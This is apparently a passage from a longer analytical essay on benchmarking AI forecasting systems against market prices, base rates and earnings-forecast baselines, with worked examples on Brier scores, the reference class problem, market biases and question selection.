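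Matching the dates works poorly for the newest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a cutoff of August 2025, and 156 of the 208 questions had resolved by then. For those questions, the last price before the cutoff is the closing price, and the outcome may be in the model's training data, so neither the price nor the model's answer is a real forecast. The comparison is cleaner for the four models with a cutoff of September 2024, because only 27 questions had resolved by then. Those models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 1.9 times the market's.

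Douven used the creator's opening price for markets that had no trades by the cutoff, even though the creator sometimes set that price after the cutoff. Leaving such cases out changed the average ratio only from 1.95 to 1.94.

All 15 of these models had Brier scores above 0.25, so they would have done better by answering 50% every time. That baseline is enough to show that they forecast badly, without comparing them to the market price. They had to answer without searching and with little reasoning, so the result is a poor guide to systems that search and reason at length.

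As with earnings, the baseline should be as up to date as the forecaster. A system that searches should be compared with the market price at the moment it submits its forecast, and a model without search should be compared with the price at its knowledge cutoff. Evaluators should use only questions that were still open at that moment.

### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times compared how well an AI system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to Good Judgment's summary, the newspaper tested the AI on past decisions, with controls to keep it from using later knowledge, and found that it did as well as the market but no better.

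That tie is weak evidence of skill, because the system relied heavily on the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tracker based on futures prices among its starting points. A system that copied those sources would also have tied with the market. Rerunning the system with market prices blocked from its searches, as Alur and colleagues did on ForecastBench, would show how well it forecasts without them.

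The superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025, according to the newspaper's finding, which Good Judgment quotes in *Alternative data*. For example, before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the superforecasters gave a cut a probability of 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was at times below 90%.

But the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and most are easy to predict shortly beforehand. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study in which Kalshi had a perfect record on them. When the market price implies a 92% chance and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.0064, so a forecaster can improve on it by at most that much. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong has a squared error of 1, which is more than 150 times as large. Sixteen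 decisions can't show whether the superforecasters' extra confidence was justified, since a forecaster who was wrong 5% of the time would still have a 44% chance of getting all sixteen right.

### Trading profits

A trader's profit tests forecasts against the live price, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose a date for comparing the two. Astral Codex Ten reports claims by founders of AI forecasting companies. One said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said their company was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell.

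If the first claim is true, luck is an unlikely explanation. A trader with no advantage who pays fair prices has the same expected wealth after every bet. The chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million is therefore at most

35 / 2,000,000 ≈ 1 in 57,000

Trading fees make the chance of succeeding by luck even smaller. We hear mostly from winners, but even if 1,000 such traders had tried, the chance that at least one would succeed by luck would be below 2%. This calculation assumes that the founder reported the whole record and added no money along the way, but there is no public audit of either.

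The forecasts would not have to be much better than the price. Suppose that contracts cost 50 cents, the true chance is 55%, and the trader stakes 10% of their money each time. Ignoring fees, the money grows by about 0.5% per bet on average, so about 2,200 bets, or around ten a day for seven months, would multiply it by 57,000. The trader's advantage in Brier score is only 0.05² = 0.0025, far too small to detect in the ForecastBench comparison. In practice, few markets could absorb such large stakes towards the end.

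A trader can also make money with forecasts that are worse than the price on average. Suppose an AI forecasts 100 markets. Its Brier score is worse than the price's by 0.01 on 95 of them and better by 0.05 on the other five, where traders have been slow to react to news. Its average score is 0.007 worse than the price's, so it would be below the copying score on ForecastBench. But if it can tell which five prices are out of date and bets only on those, it makes a profit. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar explanation, that AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced contracts that a person would need hours to find.

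The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already made most of the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest. If that is right, Kalshi's prices have become more accurate and a harder baseline to beat.

The stock-market claim is harder to judge without knowing the period and how much the portfolio's value fluctuated. If the portfolio's yearly return had a standard deviation of 20%, a lead of 25% in one year would happen by luck about one time in ten. Both companies could provide much better evidence by publishing every forecast with the market price at the time, including those they did not bet on.

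## Where does the comparison with earnings forecasting fail?

The comparison with earnings fails mainly because world events rarely come in large sets of similar cases. A one-off event has no previous value to use as a forecast, and its base rate depends on which past cases the evaluator counts as similar. The questions in a test also depend on who chose them, and many of their outcomes share a cause. The other differences are easier to deal with. For example, simple arithmetic can mostly bridge the gap between forecasting a number and forecasting a probability.

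### Which past cases count as similar?

Take again the question of whether a prime minister will leave office within six months. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, includes a formula for such cases. If k events happened in the past n years and t years remain, the chance of at least one more is

1 − e^(−kt/n)

Suppose four prime ministers of the country left office in the past 20 years, three of them in the past five. The chance of a departure within six months is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, based on the 20-year record, and 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%, based on the five-year record. A language model's forecast is 18%. The table shows its skill score against each base rate.

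| Baseline | Forecast | Model's skill score if the prime minister leaves | Model's skill score if the prime minister stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past 20 years | 10% | 0.18 | −2.58 |
| Past 5 years | 26% | −0.23 | 0.52 |

The model's forecast lies between the two base rates, so it will beat one and lose to the other whatever happens. An evaluator who chose the base-rate period after seeing the outcome could make the model win or lose. The recent years are probably more relevant, but they include only three departures, which is very little evidence. A 95% interval around the 26% rate runs from 6% to 58%.

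The evaluator could also count only minority governments, or only leaders who are behind in the polls. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hans Reichenbach described it in 1949. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects accounts of probability that aren't based on frequencies, including the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) replies that it is not really a problem, because a probability is a model's prediction and different models can reasonably predict different things. Even if that is right, an evaluator still has to choose one prediction as the baseline.

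Earnings questions have the same difficulty. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 45% of US companies beat the analysts' consensus in 1983, and roughly 75% do now. A base rate from all the years since 1983 would therefore be too low today. But thousands of companies report every quarter, so an evaluator can check which period predicts best, whereas prime ministers lose office too rarely for such a check to be very informative. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues more generally that statistical methods can reduce the problem when someone predicts many cases at once, although they can't solve it for an individual case.

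Combining several classes is a partial remedy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt to think of several reference classes, estimate a probability for each, and weight them by how informative they are. Equal weights on the two periods above give 18%, the same as the language model's forecast. But somebody has to choose the classes and the weights, so the baseline is partly a judgement. This is a serious weakness for one-off events, and the most an evaluator can do is choose the classes in advance and report results against more than one.

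### From a number to a probability

Some questions about earnings already ask for a probability. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* shows an AI system answering whether Campbell's, the food company, would report quarterly EPS above $0.39. Suppose that an analyst forecasts $0.41. The question rounds figures to the nearest cent, so the company needs at least $0.395 before rounding. If the analyst's errors are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 3 cents, the chance is

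Φ((0.41 − 0.395) / 0.03) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%

With a standard deviation of 6 cents, it is 60%. The same calculation works for the seasonal random walk if the evaluator estimates the standard deviation from that model's past errors.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues did the reverse, converting market prices into earnings forecasts. In September 2025, Polymarket began offering contracts on whether a company would beat the consensus. The researchers used past results to estimate how earnings surprises are usually distributed, then calculated the expected earnings that would match each contract's price. In the Campbell's example, a price of 69 cents would imply expected earnings of $0.41. The implied forecasts were more accurate than the analysts' forecasts.

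Dichev, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *You have a point*, used machine learning to forecast the whole range of possible earnings just before each announcement. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1[actual ≤ y])² dy

F(y) is the forecast probability that earnings will be at most y, and the second term is 1 if earnings were at most y and 0 otherwise. The squared difference between the two terms is the Brier score for the question "will earnings be at most y?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold y. If a forecaster gives only a single number, the CRPS equals the absolute error. It can therefore score last year's figure, used as a forecast, on the same scale as a language model's probabilities.

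The machine-learning model's full distributions had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) 36% lower than that of a regression that used the same inputs but gave single numbers. The model's average forecast, used as a single number, was only 18% better than the regression. The rest of the gain came from stating how uncertain the forecast was. A language model that gives probabilities could beat a random walk that gives single numbers just by stating its uncertainty, so the random walk should give a distribution too.

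People who know a company well can be bad at judging that spread. Dichev and colleagues examined about 15,000 ranges that managers had published for their own companies' earnings, and the typical range had a 30% chance of containing the result. In a separate survey, managers put that chance at 78% on average. Delta Air Lines, for example, forecast $0.65 to $0.75 a share for the first quarter of 2018. By the machine-learning model's estimate, that range had a 28% chance of containing the result, and a range with an 80% chance would have been $0.57 to $0.96. An evaluator who turned managers' ranges directly into probabilities would get a very overconfident baseline.

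This is the least serious of the differences. The conversion works only when a question has an underlying number, such as votes, deaths or prices. Questions about a resignation or a peace treaty have no such number, so they need a probability from the start.

### When the forecast shapes the outcome

If the consensus were in the middle of the likely results, companies would beat it about half the time, but they beat it in 74% of the 299 contracts that Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied. FitzGerald (2026) explains in *Polymarket Bettors Called Earnings Right 78.5% of the Time* that managers cause this by steering analysts towards a number they are confident of beating. They also have some control over the reported figure, especially where a company reports non-GAAP earnings, which exclude items the managers choose.

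Suppose the consensus forecast is $2.00 per share and the company is on track to earn $1.98. The managers exclude 3 cents of restructuring costs and report $2.01, so the consensus misses by 1 cent instead of 2. An AI that understood the business perfectly and forecast $1.98 would miss by 3 cents and lose to the consensus.

Because companies usually beat the consensus, other forecasters can also look better than they are. FitzGerald reports that, in a study by Rabetti, Shao and Zhang, Polymarket bettors called 79% of earnings results correctly and the analysts' consensus 44%. In Gómez-Cram and colleagues' sample, market prices on the day before the announcement were right 77% of the time and analysts' late forecasts 62%. Always predicting a beat would have been right 74% of the time, 12 points better than the analysts and 3 points worse than the market. A week before the announcement, the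 market was right only 68% of the time, less often than if it had always predicted a beat.

The analysts in that comparison were also at a disadvantage. The contract's threshold is the consensus on the day trading opens, so analysts count as predicting a beat only if they raise their forecasts in the following days.

For questions about whether a company will beat the consensus, the recent share of beats can easily serve as the baseline instead. For questions about the amount a company will earn, the problem is probably worst just before the announcement, when a few cents can decide which forecast was closer. It should matter much less a year ahead, when typical forecast errors are far larger than the adjustments managers can make.

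Few forecasts of world events influence what they predict. An epidemic forecast can turn out too high because it alarmed people into staying at home. But a forecast of a storm doesn't affect the storm, and most forecasts on small prediction markets go unnoticed by anyone who could change the outcome.

### Market prices have biases of their own

Traders lose money when they are wrong, so they have a stronger reason to be accurate than analysts do. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecaster was more accurate nationally than every poll-based model in the 2024 US presidential race. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little trading, were less accurate.

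A price can carry almost no information when hardly anyone trades. In Douven's study, the baseline for the four language models with the earliest knowledge cutoffs was just the opening price in about a quarter of the markets. That price is 50% unless the market's creator changes it, and beating 50% is no harder than beating a coin flip. Trading in the earnings contracts is fairly thin too, with an average volume of about $23,000. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) cites a study of infectious diseases by Dudley and Magdaleno as evidence that prediction markets don't always beat simple benchmarks.

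Even busy markets can be biased. The best-known example is the favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes earn less than bets on likely ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades. When every contract counted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% and purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.3%. A 6.3% loss on a 5-cent contract means the true chance was about 4.7%. When purchases were weighted by the money spent, the loss below 10 cents was 19%, which would put the true chance for the same contract at about 4%, though the 95% interval for that loss includes zero.

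This bias hardly affects a Brier score. A price of 5% for a 4% chance adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the expected score. It matters more to an insurer, who would overcharge by a quarter. The bias also differs between subjects, so no single correction works. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found it in politics and cryptocurrency but not in sports, and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites evidence of the opposite bias in baseball and ice hockey betting. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) adds that earlier research found that the accuracy of prices as probabilities varies with the time left before the outcome.

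Long-running contracts can also stay mispriced because betting on them ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, but the contract costs 4 cents. Betting against it costs 96 cents and returns 99 cents on average, a gain of about 3%. If a savings account pays 4% and the platform pays no interest, nobody has a reason to correct the price. Gómez-Cram and colleagues show that this effect is tiny for earnings contracts, which typically last about a week.

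Prices can also reflect information that a language model cannot access. FitzGerald lists current and former employees among the people who may bet on a company's earnings. In the test by Tao and colleagues, web searches on a new album found first-week sales projections of at most 46,000. The market price implied a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. A model that forecasts less accurately than such a price may still have reasoned well from the information it could find.

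### Questions that somebody chose

Dichev and colleagues had 283,356 quarterly results, all measuring the same quantity under broadly the same rules. Companies have to report their earnings whether or not anyone is interested. By contrast, someone has to write each question about a world event, and an evaluator then decides which questions to keep.

These choices largely determine the base rate. Of Nel's questions from Kalshi, 40% resolved yes, compared with about 12% of Murphy's market questions and 51% of Douven's. Always forecasting the base rate would score 0.24 on Nel's questions, 0.11 on Murphy's and 0.25 on Douven's.

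The mix of questions also affects how far the AI trails the market. In the test by Tao and colleagues, more than half of the forecasts were on standard sports bets, where the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score. Almost all of the gap came from other questions, such as those about album sales and film reviews. Suppose a model trails the market by 0.004 on sports and by 0.06 on everything else. Its overall gap would be about 0.01 in a test with 90% sports questions and about 0.054 in a test with 10% sports questions.

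The other difficulty is that many contracts depend on the same event. The 614,883 contracts in the Polymarket data belong to only 255,427 events, and one sports event had 144 contracts. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped the contracts by event and counted every event equally, the 6.3% loss on cheap contracts became a 4.1% gain. For example, if one event has nine contracts that each lose 20% and another has a single contract that gains 30%, the average is a 15% loss per contract but a 5% gain per event.

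Elections provide especially few independent tests of a forecaster. In the study of political markets, Kalshi was more accurate than both poll-based models in every state. If the polls missed in the same direction across the country, that one error could explain the result, so the states together count for little more than a single observation. The same study found that a trader who believed the polling site FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for control of the House would have earned 32 cents per dollar trading against Kalshi's prices. That average also depends on a single outcome, regardless of how many days of trading it includes.

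Evaluators can reduce the problem of questions sharing causes by keeping one question per event, but this left Tao and colleagues with only 144 scored questions. Companies' earnings share causes too, but researchers can add decades of data until they have several recessions. AI evaluators can't easily do the same, because a model may remember the outcomes of questions from past decades, and it may be out of date before enough new events have happened. This is probably the most damaging difference, because adding more questions about the same few events doesn't fix it.

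### Why profits revert and most events don't

Ratio-based models work as well as they do because nearly every company faces the same pressures. Competition wears down high profits, and booking profit too early reduces profit in later years. No similar pressure returns a government to normal after a crisis, so a regression on past crises may find no stable pattern.

Some events have structure that a simple baseline can use, such as a deadline. If the prime minister is still in office after three months, *AlphaBet*'s formula lowers the chance from 26% to 14%, because only half the time remains. A baseline that stayed at 26% would be too easy to beat.

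For questions about running totals, *AlphaBet* recommends comparing the pace needed to reach a threshold with the current pace. Suppose a question asks whether a country will record 1,000 measles cases this year. By the end of September it has recorded 690, and recent months have averaged 75. It would need about 103 a month to reach 1,000, but at the current pace it will end the year with about 915.

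Occasionally a rule almost determines the answer. One question in the test by Tao and colleagues would resolve yes only if more than 225 ships passed through the Panama Canal in a week, when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. All four models had read about the limits, yet three of them gave a probability between 43% and 60%, while the market price was 6%. A baseline that took the limits into account would have easily beaten those three.

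A baseline can therefore recover part of what accounting provides, but only one question at a time. An earnings model applies the same weights to thousands of companies, whereas the canal's limits don't help with a question about measles. Because someone has to find the relevant structure for each question, the baseline takes more work to build and the evaluator has more room to tune it.

### Value in rare cases

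A forecast of "no change" is usually right, but it fails when a warning would be most useful. Something similar was true of earnings. Almost a year ahead, the analysts' entire advantage over a forecast that repeated last year's figure came from the one case in six in which they predicted a fall.

An average score can hide most of the value of a warning. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 shops will flood this year. Moving a shop's stock to safety costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $20,000, so it pays to act when the chance of a flood is above 5%. A baseline of 2% for every shop never leads anyone to act, and the floods cost $400,000. A model gives 100 of the shops a 10% chance, and 10 of them flood. It gives the other 900 a chance of about 1%, and 10 of those flood too. If the 100 owners act, the total cost is

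100 × $1,000 + 10 × $20,000 = $300,000

The cost falls by a quarter, while the Brier score improves only from 0.0196 to 0.0189, a skill score of 0.04.

Bets on earnings show a similar pattern. JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street* describes a report by the brokerage Wolfe Research. When Polymarket users bet that a company would miss the consensus, it missed 44% of the time, compared with a historical rate of 18%. These calls were wrong more often than right, so they would count against the bettors in a test of accuracy. But an investor would surely want to know that the risk of a miss was more than twice as high as usual.

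If such warnings applied to 5% of companies, raising the forecast from 18% to 44% in those cases would improve the average Brier score by 0.05 × 0.26² ≈ 0.003. An evaluator could need thousands of forecasts to detect an advantage that small, by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's calculations.

Dichev and colleagues found information in the extremes that the average forecast did not contain. For each company, they calculated the chance of beating the consensus by a given number of cents, minus the chance of missing it by the same amount. In the three days around the earnings announcement, shares in the top tenth on this measure returned about 0.6 percentage points more than those in the bottom tenth.

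An evaluator can partly address this by scoring forecasts on the losses from the decisions they lead to, as in the flood example. That requires knowing who will use the forecasts and how much harm their mistakes do. It also requires enough rare events to measure the benefit, which is realistic for floods or profit warnings but not for wars between major powers.

### Fitting the baseline to the question

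The best response to these problems is to keep using baselines but choose them by type of question. Forecasts can be compared with the price where a busy market makes it informative, with the last value and trend where there is a data series, and at least with a base rate where the market is thin.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, provide the most direct evidence for this. They collected 4,974 resolved yes/no questions and gave each one the baseline available from its source: a market price, a crowd forecast or, for questions about data series, an average of simple statistical models. Four language models answered without web search or access to the baseline. The most accurate model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the recalibrated baselines. Yet combining all four models with the baselines, using separate weights for each source, improved on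 the baselines by 3.35%. Separate weights also did slightly better than a single set shared by all sources.

The language models improved the Brier score by 0.0037 on the play-money market Manifold, but by only 0.0004 on Polymarket, which is indistinguishable from zero. They got about 20% of the weight in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, and 3% in the quarter with the most. These were open-weight models working without search, so stronger systems might add more, but the pattern supports treating markets with many participants and markets with few as different baselines.

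The method depends on a record of similar questions that have already resolved. If a source has n of them, its own weights count for

n / (n + 50)

of the final weights, and the rest comes from weights estimated on all sources together. With 50 resolved questions, the source's own record counts for half. With five, it counts for 9%. If fewer than 150 questions have resolved across all sources, the method simply returns the baseline. The gain is also less certain on new data. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, it was 0.0023, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0049.

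The reply therefore works for questions about share prices, elections and economic statistics, where evaluators can learn from past results which baseline is strong. It doesn't work for events with no market, no crowd forecast and few precedents, such as the first use of a new kind of weapon. Sorting questions by type also brings back the reference class problem. The question about the prime minister could count as a Polymarket question, a question about politics or a question from a thin market, and each type could need a different baseline.
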